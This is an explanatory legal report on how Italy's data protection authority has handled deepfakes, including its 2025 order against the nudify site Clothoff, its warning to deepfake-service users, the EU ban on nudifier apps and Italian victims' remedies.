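# How Italy's data protection authority has acted against deepfakes and the nudify app Clothoff

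## Why does a data protection authority deal with deepfakes?

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's data protection authority. Parliament elects its board, which is independent of the government. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that since 2018 has governed what companies, public bodies and individuals may do with information about people. Since 2020 it has applied the GDPR to deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Part of this work concerns nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Italian documents call such an image a "deepnude". In October 2025 the Garante ordered the operator of one such app, Clothoff, to stop processing Italian users' data.

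The Garante can act against deepfakes because making one of someone requires using that person's real face, body or voice, which are personal data. A deepfake can also amount to fraud, defamation or impersonation, but those are matters for prosecutors and courts.

### The board and its chair

Pasquale Stanzione, a law professor, has chaired the board since 2020. The members choose the chair from among themselves and make decisions collectively. The chair's vote counts for more than a colleague's only in a tie. Garante Privacy's *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026), for example, is a warning to users of deepfake services that the board adopted on 18 December 2025 as decision no. 789. Four members took part: Stanzione, the vice-chair Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. Scorza presented the case as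 rapporteur, and Stanzione signed the decision as chair.

By February 2026 the board had only three members. Scorza's name no longer appears in Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), the press summary of its latest annual report. According to that summary, the board made 807 decisions in 2025, and 506 of them were corrective measures or sanctions. The current board's term ends in 2027, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026).

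Stanzione also speaks in his own name, mainly when he presents the annual report to Parliament each summer. Those speeches help explain how he thinks about synthetic media, but only the board's decisions are binding.

### Real data in a false image

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. In decision no. 789, the board counted voice and image among the "identifiers", meaning information directly linked to a person. It cited a 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data, which already treated sounds and images this way.

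A deepfake involves personal data even though it shows something that never happened. The Garante explained in its public guide, *Deepfake* (2020), that the starting material is always people's real faces, bodies and voices. Uploading a photograph and altering it are both "processing", the GDPR's word for any operation on personal data, whatever the result. The deepfake itself is also personal data if viewers can recognise the person in it. The GDPR covers false information as well as true, since Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The Garante's board added a reason specific to deepfakes, which is that their makers can use people's own voices to attribute to them ideas and thoughts they never chose to express.

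Biometric data are a narrower class, and a photograph of a face does not automatically belong to it. Under Garante Privacy's decision no. 789, the data must concern a physical, physiological or behavioural characteristic, and someone must put them through technical processing to identify the person uniquely. A bank does this when it checks a caller's voice against a stored voiceprint. A man who uploads a colleague's picture to a nudify app usually does not, because he already knows who she is and wants a fake nude image of her. Clearview AI, a US company, used biometric data to identify people through a facial recognition service built from photographs scraped off the web. The Garante fined it €20 million in March 2022 and banned its use of biometric data, according to the list of releases in Garante Privacy's *Press Room*.

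The distinction matters because anyone who processes biometric data for identification has to satisfy an extra condition under Article 9. The board left it somewhat open whether this condition applies to deepfakes. It cited only Articles 5 and 6 in its reasons for the warning, but added Article 9 in the operative part.

### The rules and the measures

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how personal data are processed. Under Article 5(1)(a), a controller must act lawfully, fairly and transparently. Someone who wants to clone a voice must therefore have a legal basis, not deceive the speaker, and tell the speaker beforehand. The legal bases, listed in Article 6, are consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, provided that the rights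 of the person concerned do not outweigh those interests. Article 9 bans the processing of "special categories" of data, including health, political opinions, sex life and biometric data for identification, unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a service from the start, which is known as data protection by design. A voice-cloning company might, for instance, check that the voice belongs to the customer before it produces anything. Recital 78, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, only encourages developers who supply software but are not controllers to take data protection into account. The board relied on both Article 25 and Recital 78 when it addressed providers in decision no. 789.

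One exclusion limits all of this. The GDPR does not apply to what a private individual does for exclusively personal or household purposes.

When the Garante finds a problem, it can choose among several measures under Article 58(2). From mildest to most severe, the main ones are these:

| Measure | Provision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Article 58(2)(a) | Notice that intended processing is likely to break the law |
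| Reprimand | Article 58(2)(b) | Formal finding that processing has broken the law, without a fine |
| Order to comply | Article 58(2)(d) | Instruction to change the processing, if need be in a set way and by a set date |
| Limitation of processing | Article 58(2)(f) | Order to stop or restrict the use of data, temporarily or for good |
| Fine | Articles 58(2)(i) and 83 | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 5, 6 or 9; half of that for Article 25 |

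The ranking is rough, because the Garante can combine a fine with a ban, as it did with Clearview, and a limitation may hurt a company that depends on data more than a fine would. In March 2023 it imposed a temporary limitation on ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service in Italy four weeks later with more transparency and rights for users. A warning is at the other end of the ranking, since it concerns future conduct and does not establish a violation. In *Regolare il futuro*, his speech of 3 July 2024, Stanzione (2024) described warnings as prevention and stressed that the authority can order corrective steps well before it fines anybody, to reduce or prevent the harm.

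### The guide of 2020 and the first inquiries

The Garante's first general statement on deepfakes was the guide already quoted, a short illustrated leaflet dated December 2020 (document no. 9512278 in the Garante's archive). The authority still offers it for download on its *Deepfake* web page, and the board cited it five years later in decision no. 789.

In its guide, Garante Privacy treats a deepfake as a particularly serious form of identity theft. Victims lose control over their image and their ideas, because viewers may misjudge what they think from invented words and gestures. A separate page covers deepnudes. According to the authority, these began as a way to discredit or blackmail celebrities, spread to ordinary people as the software became easy to obtain, and can contribute to revenge porn, sexting and child sexual abuse material. The other harms in the guide are bullying among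 young people, fake videos of politicians meant to sway voters, and cybercrime such as phishing or deceiving voice and face recognition systems.

Two ideas connect these harms. The first is informational self-determination, which the guide expresses as "I decide what I want to make known about me". The second is freedom of decision, which means that what I think and do is my choice and others may not interfere with it. The guide introduces both ideas right after its passage on manipulated voters, so the second could refer to the audience as much as to the person in the video. In decision no. 789, the board settled on the person in the video, applying both ideas to the people whose faces and voices others use. The ideas cover more than secrecy, because someone whose photograph is already public can still object to having a body or an opinion invented for them.

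The advice is more dated. Readers are advised to avoid sharing pictures of themselves and their families indiscriminately, and to look for blurred images, unnatural eye movements, a deformed mouth or odd shadows. They should not share a suspected deepfake and may report it to the platform. If they suspect a crime or a privacy violation, they can go to the police or the Garante. The visual clues fit the software of 2020, and updates were promised in a closing note as technology and law changed. A more basic problem is the claim that users' responsibility and attention are the first and most effective defence, because caution about one's own posts is little help when a classmate, an employer or a newspaper has published the picture.

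The Garante had already opened an inquiry by the time the guide appeared. In October 2020, the security firm Sensity exposed a bot on the messaging app Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women, sent in by users, into fake nudes. *Italian authorities are investigating deepfake bots on Telegram* (2020), in The Verge, reported that Sensity had counted more than 100,000 such images in public Telegram channels by July of that year. Sensity gave its data to Telegram and to law enforcement, but Telegram had not replied when the firm published *Automating Image Abuse* (2020). In an update, Sensity added that the Garante had begun investigating Telegram and would consider measures against the spread of such software. Stanzione confirmed the inquiry to Parliament in 2021.

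The second case concerned FakeYou, a service that imitated the voices of well-known people. In October 2022 the Garante wrote to its owner, The Storyteller Company, to ask how the technology worked, which personal data the company processed and why, and where it kept the data, according to IAPP's *Garante investigates app that falsifies voices*. The authority said it was worried about the misuse of personal data such as the voice. The OECD noted in *Italian Privacy Authority Investigates FakeYou AI Voice App Over Deepfake Risks* (2022) that nobody had yet reported any specific harm.

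No outcome of either inquiry seems to be public. Garante Privacy mentions neither in its English list of releases, though that list is only a selection. The Garante may have closed the files without issuing a measure, or the companies' answers may have satisfied it. Five years passed between the Telegram inquiry and the order against Clothoff.

### Stanzione on images and dignity

In his 2021 speech to Parliament, Stanzione warned that any data a person "abandons" online are lost, because they then depend on other people's choices, which are not always responsible. His example was AI software that combines nude images with faces from photographs. He argued that the more traces people leave, the more they condemn themselves to a servitude that only appears voluntary.

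In his speech of 6 July 2023, *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale*, Stanzione (2023) observed that people come to accept doctored images as true because many others have shared them, not because anyone could verify them. Two other lines in the speech were not about deepfakes. The line about confusing the person with their image concerned bystanders who film violence instead of stopping it, and the one about dignity as a limit on technology came in a passage on brain-reading devices.

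Stanzione made his most direct statement in the 2024 speech, where he said that deepfakes lead people to undervalue the unrepeatable uniqueness of each person, because they make everyone imitable, reproducible and "falsifiable". This objection is separate from the one about deception. If he is right, a fake nude does harm even when every viewer knows it is fake, and a label saying "made with AI" would not prevent that harm.

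Stanzione has also defended the Garante's role in regulating AI. He argued in 2024 that data protection law applies to AI because it governs the use of personal data to train algorithms and make automated decisions. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, a statement for a parliamentary hearing on Italy's AI bill on 7 May 2025, he wrote that data protection overlaps almost constantly with the use of AI systems. He asked for the bill to refer to all the principles of Article 5 and require proper age checks, and complained that it left the Garante's role unclear while naming two other agencies as the national AI authorities. The statement does not mention deepfakes. Carli and Gagliardi reported in *Privacy watchdog* that, when he presented the annual report two months later, he spoke of "intolerable dangers" from AI, especially for minors. The Garante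 had received a number of reports about deepfakes during 2024.

### Does consent to a photograph cover its alteration?

Both the guide and the speeches rest on the claim that a person who lets a picture be seen has not consented to whatever others make of it. The GDPR supports this fairly clearly, since it requires consent to be specific, informed and tied to a stated purpose. A woman who posts a holiday photograph agrees, at most, to show it to the audience she chose. Someone who later feeds it to a nudify app is a new controller with a new purpose, and needs his own legal basis. In his 2021 speech, Stanzione cited a ruling by Italy's highest court that people must know the logic of an algorithm before they can validly consent to its processing their data. Someone who does not know that any algorithm is involved is far from meeting that condition.

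His phrase about "abandoned" data is better read as a description of what happens in practice than as a claim that people surrender their rights when they publish pictures, since he was urging caution, not denying anyone a remedy. One GDPR rule does favour those who use public pictures. The ban in Article 9 on processing special categories of data does not cover data that people have manifestly made public themselves. But this exception lifts only the extra protection for those categories. The user still needs a legal basis under Article 6, and the woman in the example never made public the naked body that the software invented.

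A deepfake made without consent is not necessarily unlawful, and the Garante's own texts differ on this point. In its press summary of July 2026, Garante Privacy wrote that using these tools and spreading the results can lead to serious violations where the people concerned have not consented. In decision no. 789, the board more precisely warned against processing without a "suitable condition of lawfulness" and without prior information to the people concerned. Consent is only one such condition. A controller may instead invoke a legitimate interest, which then has to be weighed against the rights of the person shown. It is hard to think of an interest that would justify undressing a stranger, but much easier to think of one that would justify a satirical video of a politician.

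## Why did the Garante block Clothoff, and how far did the order reach?

Clothoff is a nudify website. Users upload photographs, mostly of women and girls, and pay for the results in credits. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) also mentions options for changing the person's pose and swapping faces. The operator is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company with staff in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

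In order no. 574 of 1 October 2025, the Garante's board declared the company's processing of personal data through the site unlawful and told it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order is a legal prohibition addressed to the company. It does not by itself make the site unreachable from Italy, although many accounts call it a block.

### From the first letter to the order

The Garante opened the case on 6 August 2025 with a formal request for information. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, the request concerned how the company processed personal data and the implications of manipulated images that could harm people's reputations.

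Two scandals over sexist websites followed later that month. On 20 August Meta removed "Mia moglie" ("My wife"), a Facebook group with about 32,000 members. On 28 August the forum Phica.eu closed after users had circulated photographs there of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and other women in politics. *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* (Cavalli, 2026) recounts both. The scandals cannot have prompted the request, which came first, but they may have added to the pressure for a quick decision. In its full annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (Garante privacy, 2026), the authority gives the broader reason that nudify services were multiplying without adequate safeguards and that many people, mostly women and some of them minors, had complained in the press about what such services had done to them.

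It is unclear whether the company answered. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app*, a post on the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, reports only that the company "allegedly" failed to give the Garante adequate documentation, which could mean that it answered poorly or not at all. This makes little legal difference, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and neither silence nor an inadequate answer does that.

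The board adopted the order eight weeks after the request. The Garante announced it on 3 October, which is why some accounts give that as the date of the order. In the English title listed in its press room, the Garante ordered an "immediate stop" to "the app that undresses people". Its stated reason for acting at once, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025), was the high risk to the rights and freedoms of the people involved, especially minors. In an urgent order like this, the Garante restricts the processing first and completes its inquiry afterwards.

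### What the board found

According to Digital Policy Alert, the order rests on Articles 5(1)(a), 5(2) and 25 of the GDPR, which require lawful, fair and transparent processing, accountability (being able to prove compliance) and data protection by design. The board found three faults.

One finding concerned children. The company had no effective way to keep minors from using the service or to stop users from uploading photographs of children. It says that it prohibits images of minors, but Article 25 requires technical and organisational measures, and a ban in the terms of use does not prevent anyone from uploading such images. Liguori and Ciapparelli do not tie this finding to a particular article. Article 25 is the most likely, because the board had relied on it in a similar case a few months earlier, in April 2025, when it held that the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika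 had broken Articles 24 and 25(1) by failing to check users' ages.

The lack of such barriers had already caused harm in Italian schools. Cavalli reports that in Latina in 2023, nine middle-school pupils came under investigation for using another nudify app on five thirteen-year-old classmates and a teacher. He also cites the association Meter, which counted 8,213 minors as victims of deepnudes in 2025.

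The company also had no system for checking that the person in the picture had consented. The board treated this as a breach of lawfulness, fairness and accountability. The person who uploads the photograph can consent to the use of his own data, such as his email address, but he cannot consent for the woman in it. A company that never contacts her cannot show that she agreed.

Liguori and Ciapparelli write that the data in question included biometric data. This is hard to reconcile with the narrow definition the board used in decision no. 789 two months later. But the result does not depend on whether the data was biometric, because the order does not rely on Article 9.

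The remaining fault was how Clothoff labelled its images. According to Liguori and Ciapparelli, who cite the order itself, the images carried the word "Fake", but it was barely visible and easy to remove. The board found this contrary to fairness and accountability. It also mentioned the AI Act's labelling duties, which did not yet apply. Some accounts, including the one by datenschutz notizen, wrongly give the impression that Clothoff did not disclose at all that its images came from AI.

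Of the three findings, this one explains the harm least well, because Stanzione's 2024 objection would still apply even if every picture had a bold, permanent "Fake" across it. The finding matters mainly because it rules out the defence that everybody knows the pictures are fake.

The GDPR also leaves a company like this little room to argue that it only supplies a tool and the user decides what to do with it. The company chose what the service does, designed the software and sells the results, so it helps decide why and how the photographs are processed, which makes it a controller. It cannot rely on the exemption for personal and household activities either. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers who provide the means for such activities, even where a user could rely on the exemption.

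### How EU law applies to a company in the British Virgin Islands

Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR applies to a controller not established in the EU if it processes the data of people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services, whether or not they pay. A site that lets people in Italy upload photographs and sells them the results is a fairly clear case, although being accessible from Italy would not be enough on its own.

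When a company has an establishment in the EU, that country's data protection authority normally leads on cross-border cases. If the company has no EU establishment, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act on its own territory under Article 55(1) of the GDPR. The Garante applied both rules in the Replika decision, according to its annual report.

Nudify apps raise a difficulty that did not arise with a chatbot. Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR refers to offering services to "such data subjects", but Clothoff offers its service to the man who uploads the picture, while the main victim is the woman in it. The better reading is that the rule covers her data too, because processing her photograph is part of serving him, and both are in the Union. A very literal reading could exclude her data because nobody offered her anything, but a foreign company could then avoid the GDPR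 by having its customers supply other people's data.

The same distinction affects the scope of the order. Liguori and Ciapparelli describe it as covering the data of Italian users, as does datenschutz notizen. By contrast, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), which restricted the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, covered the data of everyone "in Italian territory", whether or not they used the service. If the Clothoff order is as narrow as its summaries suggest, it stops a man in Milan from using the app to alter a colleague's photograph, but does not protect an Italian woman whose photograph is uploaded by a user in Munich.

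Another country's authority would have to issue its own order to stop a user in Munich. European data protection authorities exchange information on such cases through a task force on generative AI. After Italy acted against DeepSeek, the Greek, Austrian and French authorities opened their own inquiries.

### What the order could stop in practice

To comply, the company would have to identify visitors from Italy, usually by their IP address, and refuse their uploads. The Garante cannot use the order to make Italian internet providers block the site, because an order limiting processing under Article 58(2)(f) binds only the company that processes the data. AGCOM, the communications regulator, can order providers to block certain kinds of site.

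The DeepSeek case shows how much then depends on the company. The Garante had to send its order through the Italian embassy in Beijing, which passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry but could not promise any cooperation from the Chinese authorities. The two companies behind DeepSeek evidently received it, because they responded by removing the app from Italian app stores. According to the Garante, they also said they were technically unable to block access from Italy. This is doubtful, since OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to users in Italy in 2023. Many companies block access by country, although users can get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN).

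OpenAI also had a good reason to cooperate, because it had a quick way back to the Italian market. Clothoff's operator has no quick way back, since it would have to verify that every person in a photograph had agreed to appear naked, which would drive away most of its customers.

If the company ignores the order, the Garante can fine it, but the company may have no assets in the EU from which to collect the fine.

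It is unclear whether Clothoff itself stayed reachable from Italy. The closest evidence is a test of the ten most-visited nudify sites on 2 December 2026, fourteen months after the order. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) and the researcher Benjamin Shultz reported that nine of the ten were still accessible from Italy and Germany. The article identifies the sites only by codes, to avoid advertising them, so it does not show whether Clothoff was among them. Even so, an Italian user whom Clothoff turned away could easily have used another nudify site. The ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026.

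The Garante also seems to have issued no final decision and no fine. It calls the order a provisional limitation in its annual report, and Garante privacy (2026) used the same term in the press summary of July 2026. Both texts cover 2025, so their wording does not rule out a later decision. But Cavalli, writing in December 2026, also mentions only the urgent order and a wider inquiry into all nudify apps that the Garante opened alongside it. A long wait would not be unusual. In the Replika case, more than two years passed between the urgent order of February 2023 and the final decision, and the company then went to court.

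### The EU ban on nudify apps

While the case was pending, the EU moved to ban the tools themselves. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June. Regulation 2026/1744 adds the ban to the AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

In the EU, companies may no longer sell or operate AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Using such systems is also forbidden, as are systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, violations can cost up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. People can complain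 to the authorities or go directly to court.

For a service like Clothoff, the ban is simpler and stricter than the GDPR. Offering the system is itself the violation, so an authority no longer has to show what the company did with particular people's data. Such images are permissible only with explicit consent, so a provider cannot argue that it had a legitimate interest. The ban also covers the whole EU, so it applies even when the user is in Munich, at least on paper.

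The EU ban on nudifier apps lets a system stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards against non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. Examples include training a model to refuse such requests, classifying content and detecting abuse. This exception makes sense for general image generators, which have many lawful uses but which some people will always try to misuse. It fits badly with a site whose whole purpose is undressing people, where the only adequate safeguard would seem to be a real check on consent, which the Garante found Clothoff lacked. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how to apply the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

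Italy's main enforcer of the AI Act is the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Law 132 of 2025 named it as an AI authority together with the Agency for Digital Italy, and legislative decree 179 of October 2026 made it responsible for supervising the market. The Garante's formal role under the AI Act comes from Article 74, which concerns certain high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and justice. Its order against Clothoff remains valid because the AI Act does not replace the GDPR, but the Garante has no general power to enforce the new ban.

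In the introduction to its annual report, the Garante calls the 2025 law a missed opportunity "so far", because Parliament did not give the supervisory role to the Garante or another equally independent body. Cavalli makes the same complaint more sharply, pointing out that the prime minister appoints and can dismiss the agency's director. Independence from the government matters a great deal when the authority has to supervise AI that the police or ministries use, but less with nudify apps, since no Italian government has an obvious interest in protecting Clothoff. The more practical problem is that the authority that has already investigated such a service is not in charge of the ban.

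Enforcement started slowly elsewhere too. When the ban took effect, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority, and eleven countries had appointed one only provisionally. The Commission started with companies through which people find nudify apps, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading.

The sites had changed little. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten of them with an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist, so as not to violate anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard was to have users tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they had consent. Using an AI-generated picture was the responsible choice, but it lets the operators claim that their filters would have stopped a photograph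 of a real person who had not agreed. The researchers therefore suggest either giving regulators full insight into how the sites process uploaded pictures or creating a legal exemption for tests with real photographs donated by volunteers.

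## Who else is responsible, and what can a victim obtain?

The order against Clothoff bound a single company. Eleven weeks later, in decision no. 789 of 18 December 2025, the Garante's board warned people and companies that they are likely to break the GDPR themselves if they submit someone else's face or voice to a deepfake service without a legal basis and without telling that person.

### The warning to users

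The Garante had opened an inquiry on its own initiative. It found many services that generate recordings, pictures and videos from the voices or images of other people, famous or not. Many also let users post the results to the main social media platforms.

The board noted in Garante Privacy's decision that the person shown is often not the user and probably knows nothing about the processing. It added that the risks are high because others can use the results for fraud, defamation or impersonation.

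Users are controllers in their own right, even if the company behind the service is also responsible, because they choose the photograph, what the service should make of it and who will see the result. The warning also covers processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf, such as an agency that clones an actor's voice for a client's advertisement.

People can't object to a deepfake or ask for its deletion unless they know about it. When someone obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR generally allows up to a month to inform that person, or until the data is first disclosed to others if that comes sooner. The board asked for correct and transparent information beforehand, which is stricter. Informing the person first is the only workable order when the user relies on consent, but it is less clearly necessary when the user relies on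 another legal basis.

The decision mentions providers only in its reasons, where the board said they should take data protection into account from the development stage so that their customers can meet their own obligations. The operative part contains only the warning to users and an instruction to publish it in Italy's official gazette. A provider that ignores decision no. 789 therefore does not breach it, although Article 25 still binds any provider that is itself a controller.

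The Garante announced the warning on 8 January 2026, the day it appeared in the gazette. The decision names no service, but the announcement named Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff. According to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the Garante said such services often make it "extremely easy" to misuse other people's images and voices without any legal basis.

Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was in the news at the time because users had discovered that it could turn ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of real people, reportedly including minors (Privacy International, *Collateral Damage*, 2026). The board had adopted its decision before that scandal broke in January, so the warning was not a response to it, even if the announcement made it look like one.

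Unlike Clothoff, ChatGPT is a general tool with many lawful uses. The user's duties are the same with either, because they depend on what he does with the photograph.

A warning carries no penalty, but it may affect a later fine. Under the GDPR, an authority setting a fine has to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and a company that uses these tools for business can hardly claim that nobody raised the problem. Private users are less likely to know about the warning, because few of them read the official gazette.

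### When private use is exempt

The board acknowledged in its reasons that the GDPR exempts personal and household activities, and it addressed the warning only to those who use deepfake services as controllers or processors. This is close to circular for an ordinary user, because the warning applies to him only if the GDPR does, and the board did not explain how he can tell whether it does.

In the Lindqvist case of 2003, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can see them, is not a private activity. The Garante takes the same approach. Its annual report describes a mother's complaint about third parties who had posted photographs of her daughter on their social media profiles and ignored repeated requests to remove them. In July 2025 the board reprimanded them, prohibited any further use of the pictures and ordered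 them to delete what they had posted. Those photographs were real, and a fake nude on a public profile would be an even clearer case.

A man who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his phone has a better claim to the household exemption, and it probably protects him. Giving a woman's photograph to a commercial company is arguably no longer a household matter, but people routinely store family photographs with commercial cloud services, and hardly anyone thinks that makes them controllers. The woman still has a claim against the company that made the image, because the exemption does not extend to providers.

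Group chats fall between household activity and publication to an indefinite number of people. Recital 18 of the GDPR says that personal or household activity can include social networking, and a chat among five relatives fits that description. A chat among forty employees does not fit it well, but it isn't open to an indefinite number of people either. The warning would have been more useful if the board had said which chats count as personal or household activity, because a chat is an obvious place to share a picture of someone all the members know.

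### Why Grok is a case for Ireland

When it announced the warning, the Garante said it was working with Ireland's data protection authority and reserved the right to take further action, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content*. It could not simply repeat what it had done with Clothoff, because X, the platform on which Grok operates, runs its EU business from Ireland. The Irish authority is therefore the lead authority for X, and the other national authorities contribute to its decisions.

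The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X on 17 February 2026. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing the data of people in the EU, including children, to create and publish such images, whether it built in safeguards, and whether it carried out a data protection impact assessment, the study of risks that Article 35 of the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The European Commission had opened a separate investigation of Grok in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms (JURIST, *Ireland opens investigation into X's Grok images*, 2026).

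Nearly ten months later, the Irish authority does not seem to have published a decision. On a separate matter, it asked X to stop training AI models on information about third parties that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, and X did so in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

A decision by the Garante can be annulled if it acts alone against a company based elsewhere in the EU, as happened in a dispute over ChatGPT. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened sanction proceedings in January 2024, when OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU. But it held that the case passed to the Irish authority on 15 February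 2024, when that authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently, and relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, because it had decided the case on competence.

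The judgment lists the remaining exceptions. A national authority may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, or one that the lead authority declines to take. Under Article 66, it may also adopt provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, but these apply only on its own territory and last at most three months. The Garante does not seem to have used this power against X, although a chatbot that undresses children in images looks like the kind of emergency Article 66 was meant for.

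An Italian user who acts as a controller, however, falls under the Garante's jurisdiction wherever the provider is based. A warning to users is therefore a sensible step, and one of the few the Garante can take on Grok or ChatGPT without waiting for Ireland's data protection authority.

### The 48-hour procedure

Article 144-bis of Italy's privacy code is the fastest route to the Garante for someone who fears that intimate pictures are about to spread. It covers sexually explicit material that was meant to stay private, and a threat to share the material is enough to file a report. The person fills in a form on the Garante's website, and the authority has 48 hours to act.

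If the report is complete, a senior official issues an urgent order for the platforms where the material might appear to block it in advance. The board later ratifies the order. Garante privacy counted 523 such orders in 2025. Some reports failed because the person reporting sent a screenshot of a video call or chat, which did not match the file held by the person making the threat. This suggests that platforms need the original image, or something very close to it, to recognise an upload.

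Both conditions cause trouble with deepfakes. A woman who hears that a fake nude of her exists may never have seen it, so she has no file to send. An invented picture is also hard to describe as material "meant to stay private". People use the procedure for deepfakes anyway. The Garante noted in its report on 2024 that some of those who came to it feared the spread of manipulated or AI-generated material, according to *Disposizioni per la tutela dell'identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini* (Ascani, Schlein and colleagues, 2026), a bill discussed below. Accepting such reports is the better reading, since the harm is much the same and the picture appears to be a private one.

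The Garante received 823 reports of actual or feared sharing of intimate material in 2024 and 854 in 2025. Most did not concern deepfakes. The most common type was sextortion, in which a stranger threatens to publish someone's real intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. Revenge by a former partner was less frequent. The Garante does not give a separate figure for deepfakes, so the rise of about 4% does not show whether fake nudes are becoming more common.

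The authority also refers possible crimes to prosecutors. According to Garante Privacy, it made 65 referrals in 2025, and 54 of them concerned the sharing of sexually explicit images or videos without consent. Those 54 are not a count of deepfakes either. In 2024 it made only 16 referrals on all subjects. The number of reports barely changed, so the Garante was probably referring a larger share of its cases.

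Minors can also use a 2017 law on cyberbullying, which lets the Garante ask a platform to remove harmful content about them. The law covers content spread on the internet, but many of the reports in 2025 concerned private chats among friends or classmates. In those cases the Garante stayed in touch with the person and explained who could help, but did not ask a platform to remove anything.

### The criminal offence

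Since October 2025, spreading a harmful deepfake has been a separate crime. Law 132/2025, Italy's law on AI, added Article 612-quater to the criminal code. It punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading images, videos or voices of them falsified or altered with AI. The person must not have consented, and the material must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

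Prosecutors generally need a complaint from the victim, but they can proceed without one in some cases, such as when the victim cannot act for herself because of age or illness.

The offence is wider than Article 144-bis because the material does not have to be sexual. A cloned voice that makes a teacher seem to insult her pupils could qualify. But the offence is narrow in other ways. Making a deepfake is not enough, so a man who makes a fake nude and only keeps it on his phone commits no offence under this article. The requirement of deception is harder to justify. Someone who posts a fake nude with a large "made with AI" label could argue that it deceives nobody, although Stanzione's 2024 objection applies to that picture too. Other offences, such as defamation, may then apply.

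### A fake nude in a group chat

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a chatbot, has it produce a realistic nude of her and posts the picture in a group chat of thirty co-workers, one of whom tells her.

Under the GDPR she can demand that he delete the picture, and she can complain to the Garante if he refuses. He will probably claim the chat was private, but a chat among co-workers is hard to present as family or personal life. If he loses that argument, he has no legal basis for processing her data, and the Garante can reprimand him, order him to stop or fine him. The warning gives her no extra right, but it makes it harder for him to say he thought a publicly posted photograph was free to use. An ordinary complaint has no 48-hour deadline, so none of this happens quickly.

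Another country's authority may end up handling her complaint against the chatbot's provider. If the company has its EU base in Ireland, the Garante has to involve the Irish authority, whereas it could act alone against a company like Clothoff's operator. The new EU ban on nudify apps gives her a second ground for complaint if the chatbot lacked adequate safeguards. The ban is less likely to help her against her colleague, since the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

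Article 144-bis helps her keep the picture from spreading further. If the co-worker who told her sends her the file, she can pass it to the Garante, which can order platforms such as Instagram to block it before anyone uploads it there. It helps less with the chat itself, because the operator of an encrypted service such as WhatsApp cannot see what members send one another, and the picture may already be on thirty phones.

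The criminal complaint puts the most pressure on the man himself. He shared the picture without her consent, it looks real, and the harm to her at work is easy to show. If he says that everyone in the chat knew it was a joke, she can answer that the test under the article is whether the picture is capable of deceiving, and that a co-worker who forwards it will not pass on that context. Anyone who forwards it risks the same charge. She can also ask a civil court for an urgent injunction and damages, though she will usually need a lawyer.

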